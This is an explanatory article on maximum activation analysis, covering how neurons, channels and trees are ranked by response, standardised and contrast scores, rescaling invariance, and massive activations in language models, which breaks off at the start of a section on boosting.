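# Maximum activation analysis: finding which parts of a model respond most strongly to particular observations in trees and neural networks

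## What maximum activation analysis is and what it is said to show

Maximum activation analysis finds the parts of a machine learning model that respond most strongly to one observation (such as a customer record, an image or a passage of text) or to a group of similar observations. In a neural network, these parts are usually neurons, and the strongest response is the largest output. In a model made of decision trees, they are individual trees, and the strongest response is the most accurate prediction. The name comes from *Ideas on interpreting machine learning* (2017), by Hall, Ambati and Phan, a survey of ways to explain models, written for an audience that included banks and insurers.

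The article illustrates the method with two customers, one good and one fraudulent. A drawing shows the same neural network processing each customer's record, with the three neurons that give the largest outputs marked in red. These three neurons differ between the customers, which Hall and colleagues take as a sign that the network treats the two classes of customer differently internally. They say that if the pattern held for many good and many fraudulent customers, it would also indicate that the model's internal mechanisms are stable and dependable. The drawing, which they call idealized, shows what the method might find and is not based on measurements.

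### Neurons, trees and residuals

A neural network turns an observation into a prediction through a large number of small calculations, its neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function:

$$a = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of incoming numbers, $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights, $b$ the bias, $\sigma$ the fixed function, and $a$ the neuron's activation for that observation. A common choice of $\sigma$, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Researchers often say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is significantly different from zero, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) puts it.

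For example, a neuron in a fraud model might receive the number of purchases in the past hour, with weight 0.8, and the age of the account in years, with weight −0.5, and have a bias of −0.4. A customer with five purchases and a two-year-old account produces 4.0 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 2.6, so the neuron fires. A customer with one purchase and a ten-year-old account produces −4.6, which the rectified linear unit turns into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to bring the network's predictions close to the known answers in past data. Maximum activation analysis begins after training, when the weights no longer change.

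Neural networks arrange neurons in layers. The first layer receives the observation, each later layer receives the outputs of earlier ones, and the last gives the prediction. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes an image classifier with about ten layers of hundreds of neurons each, in which one neuron might respond to a dog's ear and one in an earlier layer to a high-contrast vertical line. Image networks also group neurons into channels, or filters, which detect the same pattern at every position in the image.

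Decision trees, by contrast, are "data-derived flowcharts", as Hall and Gill (2019) call them in *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*. Each branching point tests one input variable, for instance whether the customer made more than two purchases in the past hour. The observation follows the branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction for every observation that arrives there. Analysts usually combine many trees into a tree ensemble. A random forest averages the predictions of its trees. Boosting adds trees in sequence, each one correcting errors that the earlier trees left.

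The residual is the true value minus the predicted value. Suppose a customer is fraudulent, which the data record as 1. If one tree sends this customer to a leaf that predicts 0.7, its residual is 0.3; if a second tree predicts 0.9, its residual is 0.1. A low residual is one close to zero, whether positive or negative.

Neurons, channels, layers, trees and leaves are all *units*, in the sense of internal parts whose responses an analyst can rank.

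### The definition and its scope

According to Hall and colleagues, the analyst finds or simulates examples that draw the strongest response from particular neurons, layers or filters of a neural network, or from particular trees of an ensemble. For trees, they propose that a low residual is analogous to a high-magnitude output from a neuron. In the example above, the tree that predicted 0.9 would count as the more strongly excited of the two. The analogy is loose because computing a residual, unlike computing an activation, requires knowing the true answer. Hall and colleagues describe the method as a general idea that probably takes a different form in each kind of model.

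They class maximum activation analysis as local in scope because it follows particular observations into identifiable parts of the model. A global interpretation describes the whole relationship that a model has learned between its inputs and its predictions, often using averages, while a local interpretation covers a small region of that relationship, such as one customer or a cluster of similar customers. They argue that a complicated function is more likely to behave simply over a small region, so a description of that region can be more accurate.

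The method soon disappeared from Hall's own surveys. In the first edition of *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, Hall and Gill (2018) reuse the 2017 article's classification scheme and many of its techniques, but they never mention maximum activation analysis. None of the 24 tables of techniques in the second edition covers it. The 2017 article's entry on LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, recommended pairing it with maximum activation analysis, but the later entries on LIME omit that advice. Neither edition gives a reason. An objection to model-specific methods is very unlikely to be the reason, because both editions keep treeinterpreter, which works only on tree models and splits a prediction into a contribution from each input variable.

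### Two directions of search

The 2017 definition in fact covers two different searches. One starts from an observation and ranks the units by how strongly they respond to it. The drawing of the two customers shows this search. The other starts from a unit and ranks the observations, and the words about finding examples that maximally activate certain neurons describe that one. Both can use the same table of activations, with a row for each observation and a column for each neuron. The numbers in this one are invented:

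| Customer | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, buying abroad | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Fraudulent, buying at home | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Good, buying abroad | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Good, buying at home | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Neuron 2 has the highest activation in the first row, for this fraudulent customer, but it responds to purchases abroad rather than to fraud. Its column shows that its second-highest activation comes from a good customer on a trip and that its value for the other fraudulent customer is close to zero. An analyst who read only the row could easily conclude that neuron 2 detects fraud. Neuron 3, which came second in the row, is the only neuron with high activations for both fraudulent customers and low ones for both good customers.

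So the search from an observation yields a list of unit numbers, which can't be interpreted until someone has looked at what else activates those units. Current work on language models also depends on both steps. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method on the Transformer Circuits Thread that starts from a single prompt and draws a graph of the units active on it, with lines showing how one unit affects another. These units are features, which a second network learns as replacements for the model's neurons. With the features in place, the outputs matched the original model's in only about half of cases. Reading the graph requires knowing what each feature responds to, which can't be learned from the one prompt alone.

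Descriptions of what a unit responds to come mostly from its top-activating examples, the observations in a dataset on which it gives its largest values. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers select the passages of text that activate a unit most and mark each word or word fragment with its relative activation, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. Earlier work had suggested that using more than five or ten passages brings little improvement. A variant, MaxAct\*, stores a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and draws 15 inputs from them at random. A language model can then write the description. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced descriptions this way for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. *NeuronScope* (2026) also starts with high-activation examples, but splits and refines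 the descriptions in several further steps.

The analyst chooses how far down the column of activations to go. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) examines a layer of 32 neurons in a network that classifies sounds. For each neuron, clips that reach at least 60% of its highest activation in the test set form a strong group, and clips at or below 20% form a weak group. The paper explains the neuron by the concepts that distinguish the two groups. It treats both cut-offs as heuristic.

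Searching for the inputs that most excite a unit is much older than the 2017 article and comes from neuroscience. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to experiments in which researchers looked for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire hardest. Neuroscientists still do this, now with models. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) runs 1.2 million photographs through a "digital twin", a model that predicts how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond, and records the images predicted to excite each neuron most and those predicted to suppress it most. Many of these cells are fairly active even at rest, so the most exciting images alone would show only half of what they encode.

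The direction of search also affects whether the explanation is local or global. Searching a row of the table concerns one customer, which fits the label "local" in the 2017 article. *DORA* (2022) describes methods that look for a neuron's strongest input as attempts to explain the neuron globally, which fits searching a column, since a column covers everything the neuron does across the data. Even a complete column falls far short of explaining the whole model.

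### Found and generated examples

An analyst who starts from a unit can search real data for the inputs that activate it most strongly, or construct such inputs. The model might encounter real examples in use, but things in the world occur together. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes a channel whose strongest images all show a dog with a tennis ball. Nobody can tell from those images whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both.

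Constructed examples avoid this. The technique for making them is activation maximisation, and despite the similar name it is only one ingredient of maximum activation analysis. With the network's weights fixed, the aim is to find the input $x^*$ for which the activation $h$ of a chosen unit is as large as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x h(x)$$

The usual procedure is gradient ascent. It starts from random noise, works out for every pixel how a small change would affect the activation, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

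$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x h(x_t)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. The procedure works like training, except that it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the procedure finds a local maximum, so a different starting point may lead to a different picture. The paper also extends the technique to vision transformers, a newer design of image network, and to units in their intermediate layers.

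Gradient ascent alone tends to produce images that don't resemble anything recognisable. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) explains that extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns can drive an activation very high, and nothing in the formula keeps the result close to a real photograph. Researchers therefore add a penalty, for instance on large differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps. They can also search for an image that minimises the activation. Molnar's chapter shows a neuron in Inception V1, an older image network, that responds most strongly to wheels. Minimising its activation produces an image of something that appears to have eyes.

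*Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) compared real and artificial images on CaffeNet, an older image network. For one unit in the output layer, the best of 1,431,167 real images gave an activation of 40.55. A search algorithm improved artificial images over successive generations, and the best image in the last generation gave 72.42. A neuron's top-activating examples are therefore only the strongest in a particular dataset, and other inputs might activate it much more strongly.

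Nearly all of this work concerns images. According to *Learned Features*, the same search is technically possible on customer records; for a model of credit default, the result would be a combination of prior loans, mobile phone contracts, address and dozens of other entries, which might not match any possible customer. Trees need a different search because a tree's output is constant between thresholds, so gradient ascent has no gradient to follow.

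### Five claims for the method

Hall and colleagues make five claims about what maximum activation analysis can do. They offer no data for any of them.

1. It exposes the internal structure of a complex model, by identifying the parts that particular observations excite most.
2. It can show that a model handles obviously different records with different internal mechanisms and obviously similar records with similar ones, which is a reason to trust the model.
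3. If these differences recur over many examples, the mechanisms are stable and dependable.
4. When different types of observation consistently excite the same parts, this reveals interactions, and interactions that match what experts know about the field are a further reason for trust. (An interaction, in statistics, is a case where the effect of one input variable depends on the value of another.)
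5. It can test stability: the analyst alters the data slightly, simulates an unusual situation or waits for the data to change over time, and checks whether the same observations still excite the same parts.

The fourth claim is hard to reconcile with the second. If good and fraudulent customers excite different neurons, that counts in the model's favour under the second claim, but if they excite the same neurons, that counts as a discovery about interactions under the fourth. Unless analysts decide beforehand which result to expect, they can treat either one as a success. The article also doesn't explain how shared neurons show that variables interact. Two kinds of customer might excite the same neuron because of a single variable, such as a purchase abroad, without any interaction.

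Most of the claims concern trust, and Hall later took a stricter position on it. In the 2019 edition, Hall and Gill argue that explanations help people understand a model and appeal its decisions but are not enough to justify trusting it. Their example is a boosted tree ensemble that predicts credit card default. Explanation techniques showed that it relied far too heavily on one variable, the customer's most recent repayment status. When the latest payment was late, the model usually could not predict that a customer would pay on time, and when the latest payment was on time, it usually missed defaults.

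## How strongly excited neurons are found in a network

Hall and colleagues give no formula for scoring how strongly an observation excites a neuron. An analyst redoing their drawing with real customers must decide how to turn a neuron's many activations into a single number and what to compare that number with. These choices can completely change which neurons rank highest.

### Recording, pooling and averaging

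The analyst runs each observation through the trained network and records activations with hooks, which are short pieces of code that copy a layer's output each time the layer runs. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, recorded language models this way on 5,000 texts, or about 19.5 million tokens (words or word fragments). They kept only summary figures for each component, such as the mean, standard deviation and maximum, so they didn't have to store every activation. The maximum is the least steady of these figures because it depends on a single value. It varied by up to 10.1% between repeats when they repeated the scan on random subsets of 1,000 texts.

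A fraud model computes each neuron once per customer. An image network computes each channel at every position in the image, and a language model computes each neuron once per token. In both cases, the analyst must pool the values for each channel or neuron into one. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a study of the image classifier GoogLeNet, describes a layer's activations as a cube, with two sides for the position in the image and the third for the channel. Pooling reduces the cube to a single column of numbers, one per channel.

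A channel's responses across positions are usually summarised by their maximum or their mean, and the two can rank channels differently. Suppose a layer has 49 positions, and one channel outputs 9 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, while another outputs 1 everywhere. The first channel has the higher maximum (9 against 1), but the second has the higher mean (1 against 0.18). The maximum suits a search for small objects and the mean suits textures or backgrounds, so the choice depends on what the analyst is looking for. Both discard where in the picture the channel responded. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of a channel for floppy ears that helps the network recognise a Labrador, which is more informative if we also know where it responded. But keeping every position separate leaves tens of thousands of numbers per image, too many for anyone to read.

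To study a group of observations, the analyst next averages the pooled activations over the group. An average of 2.4 over ten customers may mean that all ten are near 2.4, or that one is at 24 and nine are at zero. The neuron responds to the group only in the first case, so the analyst should also check how many members exceed the neuron's usual level.

### Raw, standardised and contrast scores

Write $a_j(x)$ for the pooled activation of neuron $j$ on observation $x$, and $|G|$ for the number of observations in group $G$. The raw score is the group average:

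$$r_j(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G} a_j(x)$$

For a single customer, the group has one member and the raw score is just the activation.

The standardised score compares this average with the neuron's own behaviour on reference data, where it has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$z_j(G) = \frac{r_j(G) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A score of 3 means that the group's average lies three standard deviations above the neuron's usual level. To compare two groups directly, the analyst can use a contrast score:

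$$d_j(G,H) = \frac{r_j(G) - r_j(H)}{\sigma_j}$$

The last step is to sort the neurons by whichever score the analyst has chosen and keep the top few.

Here is an invented example with four neurons. The reference data are a broad sample of customers, and the two groups make up only a small part of it.

| Neuron | Reference mean | Standard deviation | Good customers, average | Fraudulent customers, average | Good, standardised | Fraudulent, standardised | Contrast, fraudulent minus good |
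|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Neuron A has the highest raw score for both groups because it outputs about 50 for everyone. An analyst who followed the 2017 article would mistake this shared neuron for evidence of an interaction. On the standardised score, C ranks first for the good customers, and B ranks first for the fraudulent ones, followed by D, as in the 2017 drawing. On the contrast score for fraud, B and D rank highest and C ranks lowest.

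The standardised score depends heavily on the reference data. In most fraud data, nearly all customers are good, so if the analyst used the whole data set as the reference, the average activations for good customers would almost equal the reference means and no neuron would stand out for them. The contrast score largely avoids this problem because the reference mean cancels out, although the standard deviation still comes from the reference data.

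Standardising also gives rarely firing neurons high scores when they do fire. A neuron that outputs 1 for one customer in 10,000 and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it scores about 100 on that customer, far above anything in the table. This may be what the analyst is looking for or a quirk of one record. A neuron that never fires on the reference data has a standard deviation of zero, so it has no score.

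A high score on a single customer is not surprising in itself. If activations followed a normal distribution, a typical customer would push about 13 of every 10,000 neurons more than three standard deviations above their means. Every customer has three highest-scoring neurons, even one whom the network treats in an ordinary way. Chance affects group averages less. With 100 unrelated customers, it moves the average by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so A's score of 0.5 for the good customers would probably reflect a real but small difference.

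### Why raw size is arbitrary

The problem with raw scores extends beyond neuron A. In a network of rectified linear units, the function the network computes does not determine how large one neuron's activation is relative to those of other neurons.

Take a neuron with incoming weights $\mathbf{w}$, bias $b$ and an outgoing weight $v$ to some neuron in the next layer. Divide $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ by 100, and multiply $v$, along with every other outgoing weight, by 100. The rectified linear unit has the property that $\mathrm{ReLU}(cs) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ for any positive $c$: if $s$ is positive both sides equal $cs$, and otherwise both are zero. So the next neuron now receives

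$$100v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b}{100}\right) = 100v \cdot \frac{1}{100}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

which is exactly what it received before. The same holds for every neuron in the next layer, so all later activations and every prediction stay the same. Only this neuron's own activation has changed, to a hundredth of its old value. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves the result for any neuron and any positive constant. Since each neuron can have its own constant, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out, every such network belongs to an infinite family of networks with different weights and identical predictions.

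Applying this rescaling to neuron A lowers its averages to 0.505 and 0.502, so C now has the highest raw score for the good customers and B has the highest for the fraudulent ones. If the analyst instead multiplies D's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divides its outgoing weights by 1,000, D's averages become 200 and 900, and D comes first for both groups. With suitable constants, the analyst can put any neurons with positive averages in any order. A raw ranking therefore depends partly on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's weights.

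Standardised scores survive. Dividing a neuron's activations by 100 also divides its reference mean and standard deviation by 100, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{r_j/100 - \mu_j/100}{\sigma_j/100} = \frac{r_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The same cancellation occurs in the contrast score. However, software sometimes adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and the cancellation then fails for neurons whose activations are very small.

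A search that starts from a unit compares one neuron's activations on different observations. Rescaling the neuron multiplies all of them by the same number, so its top-activating examples stay in the same order. A search that starts from an observation compares different neurons with one another, so rescaling can change their order.

How far this argument applies depends on the function $\sigma$ inside each neuron. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such equivalences, lists the rectified linear unit and its "leaky" variant among the functions that allow rescaling. The hyperbolic tangent, common in older networks, allows only a change of sign. Flipping the sign of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights turns an activation of 0.9 into −0.9 but does not change the network's predictions. In such a network, it makes sense to rank neurons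 by the absolute value of their standardised scores.

Many current language models use SwiGLU, a design in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth curve, and multiplies the two results. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the other sum can be rescaled without changing what the network computes, as long as the outgoing weights are corrected to compensate, but the gate cannot. The neuron's output is proportional to the sum that can be rescaled, so the raw ranking is arbitrary here too. The scaling factor can be negative, so the sign of an activation is also arbitrary.

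Some software routinely rescales neurons, as Kim (2026) observes in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Programs that compress models, for example, even out the range of weights in neighbouring layers, or shift scale from the activations into the weights. Two copies of the same model can therefore give different rankings of neurons by raw activation. Kim's experiments concern rankings by gradient, the rate at which a model's error changes as its weights change. In one text classifier, two versions with identical predictions gave lists of the 22 least important attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens, that differed in four heads. After Kim removed the listed heads, one version had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%.

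Standardising corrects only differences of scale. It doesn't help with compression methods that rotate a layer's internal representation, because each new unit is then a mixture of the old ones and the old ranking has no counterpart in the new model.

### High scores and large contributions

Even a sound score measures only how unusual a neuron's response is. Its effect on the prediction also depends on the outgoing weights. Suppose that the four neurons feed directly into the output, a fraud score that is a weighted sum. Then neuron $j$, with outgoing weight $v_j$, contributes

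$$c_j(G) = v_j\,\bigl(r_j(G) - \mu_j\bigr)$$

to the difference between group $G$ and the reference average. Let B have an outgoing weight of 0.1 and D one of 2.0. For the fraudulent customers, B moves the output by 0.1 × (2.4 − 0.4) = 0.2, and D moves it by 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 1.4. B has the higher standardised score, 4.0 against 3.5, but D contributes seven times as much. Rescaling can't disturb this result, because whatever it takes from the activation it adds to the outgoing weight.

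Subtracting the reference mean is important here. If A had an outgoing weight of 0.1, its activation times its weight would be 5.02 for the fraudulent customers, more than for any other neuron whose weight the example gives. But nearly all of that is a constant that A adds for everybody, and only 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, distinguishes these customers from the reference sample.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) uses two terms from neuroscience for the same distinction. A neuron's receptive field is what it responds to, and its projective field is how it affects the output. Activations reveal the receptive field, while contributions combine both fields.

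A neuron deep inside a network has no single outgoing weight to the prediction, since its output passes through many later neurons. The simplest substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the output $y$ rises as the activation $h_j$ rises, which gives the estimate

$$h_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this estimate and describes it as a linear approximation, which assumes that the rate stays the same from zero to the actual activation. The rate often changes. If the predicted probability of fraud is already close to 1, a small increase in any one neuron's activation barely changes it, so every neuron gets a contribution near zero, including those that raised the probability. Melander and colleagues mostly use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of steps, ten in their case, between a baseline and the actual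 activations. The contributions then add up to the output that the analyst wants to explain, apart from the error caused by using so few steps.

They computed both quantities for the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 photographs. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so a list of strongly active channels is likely to include many that matter little to the classification. Contributions can also be negative, whereas a rectified linear unit never outputs less than zero. The activation alone therefore can't show when a highly active channel counts against the class the network chooses. Pooling can also hide negative contributions. In the earlier layers, the same channel often raised the output at some positions in the image and lowered it at others by a similar amount, so much of its effect cancelled in the sum.

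Another measure takes less compute and needs no gradients. It multiplies a neuron's activation by the norm (overall size) of its outgoing weights. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) uses it to look for neurons that matter when a model receives harmful inputs, on the grounds that activation alone does not indicate how much a neuron influences the next stage. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) notes that a version using the average absolute activation stays the same under rescaling. But a norm is never negative and covers the neuron's effect in every direction, so an analyst can't use it to determine whether the neuron pushed towards fraud or away from it. All these contributions are calculations, and an analyst can check one by changing the neuron and measuring what happens to the output.

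### Massive activations

Some activations in language models behave like neuron A. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a handful of activations that were thousands of times larger than the rest and stayed almost the same whatever the text. They counted an activation as massive if it exceeded 100 and was at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, an older model from Meta, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

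For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, to which every layer adds its output. Massive activations are entries in this list, not the outputs of single neurons. In LLaMA2-7B they appeared only in entries 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts the largest one averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141. Ranking the entries of the hidden state by raw size would put the same ones at the top whatever the text was about.

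In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations appear in Llama-3.2-1B even on sequences of five tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. They traced these activations to one early layer and to one of its 2,048 inputs, number 894. In one random sequence, this input had a value of 8.8 on the first token, while all the others were below 2 in absolute value. When they replaced the layer's inputs with random numbers, the output contained massive activations if the largest number was in position 894, but not if it was in either of two other positions. By their analysis, almost the whole effect passes through one neuron in that layer, number 1417. The massive activations therefore originate in ordinary neurons, as *House of Cards* (2024) had also found. Mao and colleagues identified a controlling input of this kind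 in all six models they examined.

Once such a value is in the hidden state, it stays there through most of the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, divide each layer into two blocks and follow the values from block to block. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks adds the extreme values, the blocks in between hardly change them, and the 62nd cancels them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign. An analyst who compared layers would find the same entries at the top in most of them, and might mistake one early addition that later layers carry along for a persistent mechanism.

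The phenomenon still occurs in newer models, but its size varies enormously between them. Of the 24 recent versions of open models in the main survey by Chen and colleagues, 20 met the 2024 definition. The largest value was 696,320, in a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Three of the four that did not meet the definition belonged to the Qwen3.5 family, with peaks between 122 and 956. The number of parameters did not reliably predict the size of the peak. The phenomenon also occurs outside language models. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found it in several image networks, including a simple one that they trained to recognise handwritten digits. That network had connections that add each layer's input to its output. Without such connections, large values still arose in early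 layers but mostly did not spread.

Changing a model's design can reduce massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a largest value of 378 in a version of the language model Pythia-410M with an extra gate on its attention mechanism, compared with 17,536 in the ordinary version. Other changes make no difference. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes giving models a separate, protected channel for their answers, in case massive activations arose because the hidden state served too many purposes. The massive activations reappeared inside the new channel.

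In some models, values this large matter a great deal. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model could no longer predict text at all. But when they set the same values to their averages over other texts, performance hardly changed. Performance therefore depends on these averages, and hardly at all on the small variations around them from text to text.

Some other models work about as well without even the constant. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B, and it made no difference in OPT-6.7B. The researchers found no reliable way to tell in advance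 which models would be badly affected.

Standardised scores can remove these values from the ranking, provided that the analyst pools before standardising. In LLaMA2-7B, a text on which the largest entry reaches 2,622 scores (2,622 − 2,556.8) / 141, or about 0.5, relative to the same entry's peaks on other texts, which makes it no more remarkable than neuron A. Suppose the analyst instead computes the mean and standard deviation over all tokens, and the entry is 2,557 on one token in every 4,096 and zero on the rest. Its mean is then 0.6 and its standard deviation about 40, so it scores about 64 on the first token of every text and returns to the top of the ranking.

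## How strongly excited trees and leaves are found in an ensemble

A neuron can output zero for some observations, but every observation passes through every tree in an ensemble and reaches exactly one leaf in each. Every customer who goes through a forest of 500 trees reaches 500 leaves, so "excited" has to mean something other than "reached". Hall and colleagues chose accuracy, so the most excited trees are those with the lowest residuals. They give no formula for this either, and the obvious formulas behave quite differently in the two main kinds of ensemble.

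### Residuals in a random forest

To build a random forest, software first draws a separate training sample for each tree. It picks observations from the original data at random and puts each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times in this bootstrap sample and others not at all. It then grows a tree on the sample, considering only a few randomly chosen input variables at each branching point. For numerical predictions, Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, took the plain average of the trees. With $T$ trees, and with $h_t(x)$ for the prediction of tree $t$, the forest's prediction and the tree's residual are

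$$F(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(x), \qquad r_t(x) = y - h_t(x)$$

where $y$ is the true value. For one observation, the analyst reads off the prediction in the leaf it reaches in each tree, subtracts it from the true value, and sorts the trees by the absolute size of the result.

Suppose the true value is 10 and the forest has five trees:

| Tree | Prediction | Residual | Forest's prediction without this tree |
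|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | −0.1 | 10.25 |
| 2 | 14 | −4 | 9.28 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 11.28 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 10.53 |
| 5 | 12 | −2 | 9.78 |

The five trees predict 10.22 on average. Tree 1 has the lowest residual, and tree 2 has the largest output. Each tree has a weight of one-fifth in the average, so neither ranking identifies a tree that the forest relies on more than the rest. Removing tree 1 changes the prediction the least. Trees 2 and 3 both miss by 4, but in opposite directions, and removing either one moves the prediction by about 1.

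Forests depend on this kind of cancellation. The forest's residual is the average of its trees' residuals, here −0.22. Breiman proved that, if each tree is right on average, the forest's expected squared error is at most the trees' average squared error multiplied by the correlation between their residuals. A forest can therefore be accurate even when its trees are not, provided their residuals are only weakly correlated. On a vowel dataset with 11 classes, the individual trees misclassified 30.4% of observations and the forest only 3.4%. Attributing a customer's prediction to a single tree leaves out most of what makes the forest accurate.

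The ranking is also very coarse when trees vote for a class. A tree that outputs only "fraud" or "good" has an absolute residual of zero if it is right and one if it is wrong. If 400 of 500 trees classify a customer correctly, those 400 tie for first place.

### Residuals on training data

The five residuals above are informative only if none of the trees trained on the observation. Many programs grow a tree until each leaf is pure, meaning all the training observations in it have the same true value. Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2022), in *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, mention that scikit-learn, a popular software library, does this by default. A fully grown tree usually returns the exact true value of any observation it trained on, so the residual is zero. This fails when, for example, two customers have identical records but different outcomes, because no branching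 point can separate them.

Most trees have trained on any given observation. If the data contain $n$ observations and the software makes $n$ draws, the chance that it never picks a particular one is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.368$$

so the observation is in about 63.2% of the samples. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, use this figure to work out how often a forest reproduces its own training labels. In a forest of 500 trees, about 316 tie at zero.

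We learn nothing about the customer from these 316 trees except that the random draw for each one included the customer's record. Worse, any two customers in the training data, however different, have about 200 zero-residual trees in common (0.632 × 0.632 × 500). Someone looking for trees that both good and fraudulent customers excite would find these 200 and might well report an interaction.

Larger leaves reduce the problem without removing it. In his experiments on numerical predictions, Breiman did not split any group of fewer than five observations, so a leaf could hold up to four with different values. But an observation's own value still counts towards the average in its leaf. If the leaf holds $m$ training observations and $\bar{y}_{\text{others}}$ is the average of the other $m-1$, the residual is

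$$y - h_t(x) = \frac{m-1}{m}\,\bigl(y - \bar{y}_{\text{others}}\bigr)$$

With four observations in the leaf, the residual is three-quarters of what it would be if the prediction used only the other three. The tree's splits were also fitted to data that included this observation, which usually lowers the residual further.

The analyst should therefore use only out-of-bag residuals, which come from the roughly 184 trees whose samples did not include the observation. Breiman used the same left-out observations to estimate a forest's error, and cites evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a separate test set the same size as the training set. Alternatively, the analyst can compare all 500 trees on held-out data, such as customers excluded from the training of every tree.

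Even an honestly measured residual can be low by chance. Suppose the predictions of 184 trees are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 3. The closest prediction will typically miss by only about 0.02, even if no tree is better suited to this customer than the others.

Groups help with this, because a tree is unlikely to be lucky many times over. The group score is the average absolute residual:

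$$e_t(G) = \frac{1}{|G_t|}\sum_{x \in G_t} |y - h_t(x)|$$

where $G_t$ contains the members of group $G$ that tree $t$ did not train on. Taking absolute values first is essential. A tree that misses one customer by 4 and another by −4 has an average signed residual of zero, which would make it look perfect.

In a group of 50 training customers, the analyst can judge each tree on only about 18, and these 18 differ from tree to tree. One tree may look better than another because its customers are easier to predict. Held-out data also avoid this problem, since every tree is judged on the same customers.

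Some trees are more accurate than others across all customers. A tree with an average error of 1.0 on fraudulent customers and 1.0 on all customers ranks above one with 1.5 on fraudulent customers and 3.0 on all customers, but only the second is more accurate on fraudulent customers than on customers overall. Subtracting each tree's average error on fraudulent customers from its average error on reference data would put the second tree first. This serves the same purpose as standardising a neuron's activation.

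### Residuals in boosting

In boosting, a tree's job depends on the trees before it. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, developed the general form of the method, gradient boosting. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, a paper on a boosting library from the company Yandex, write each step as

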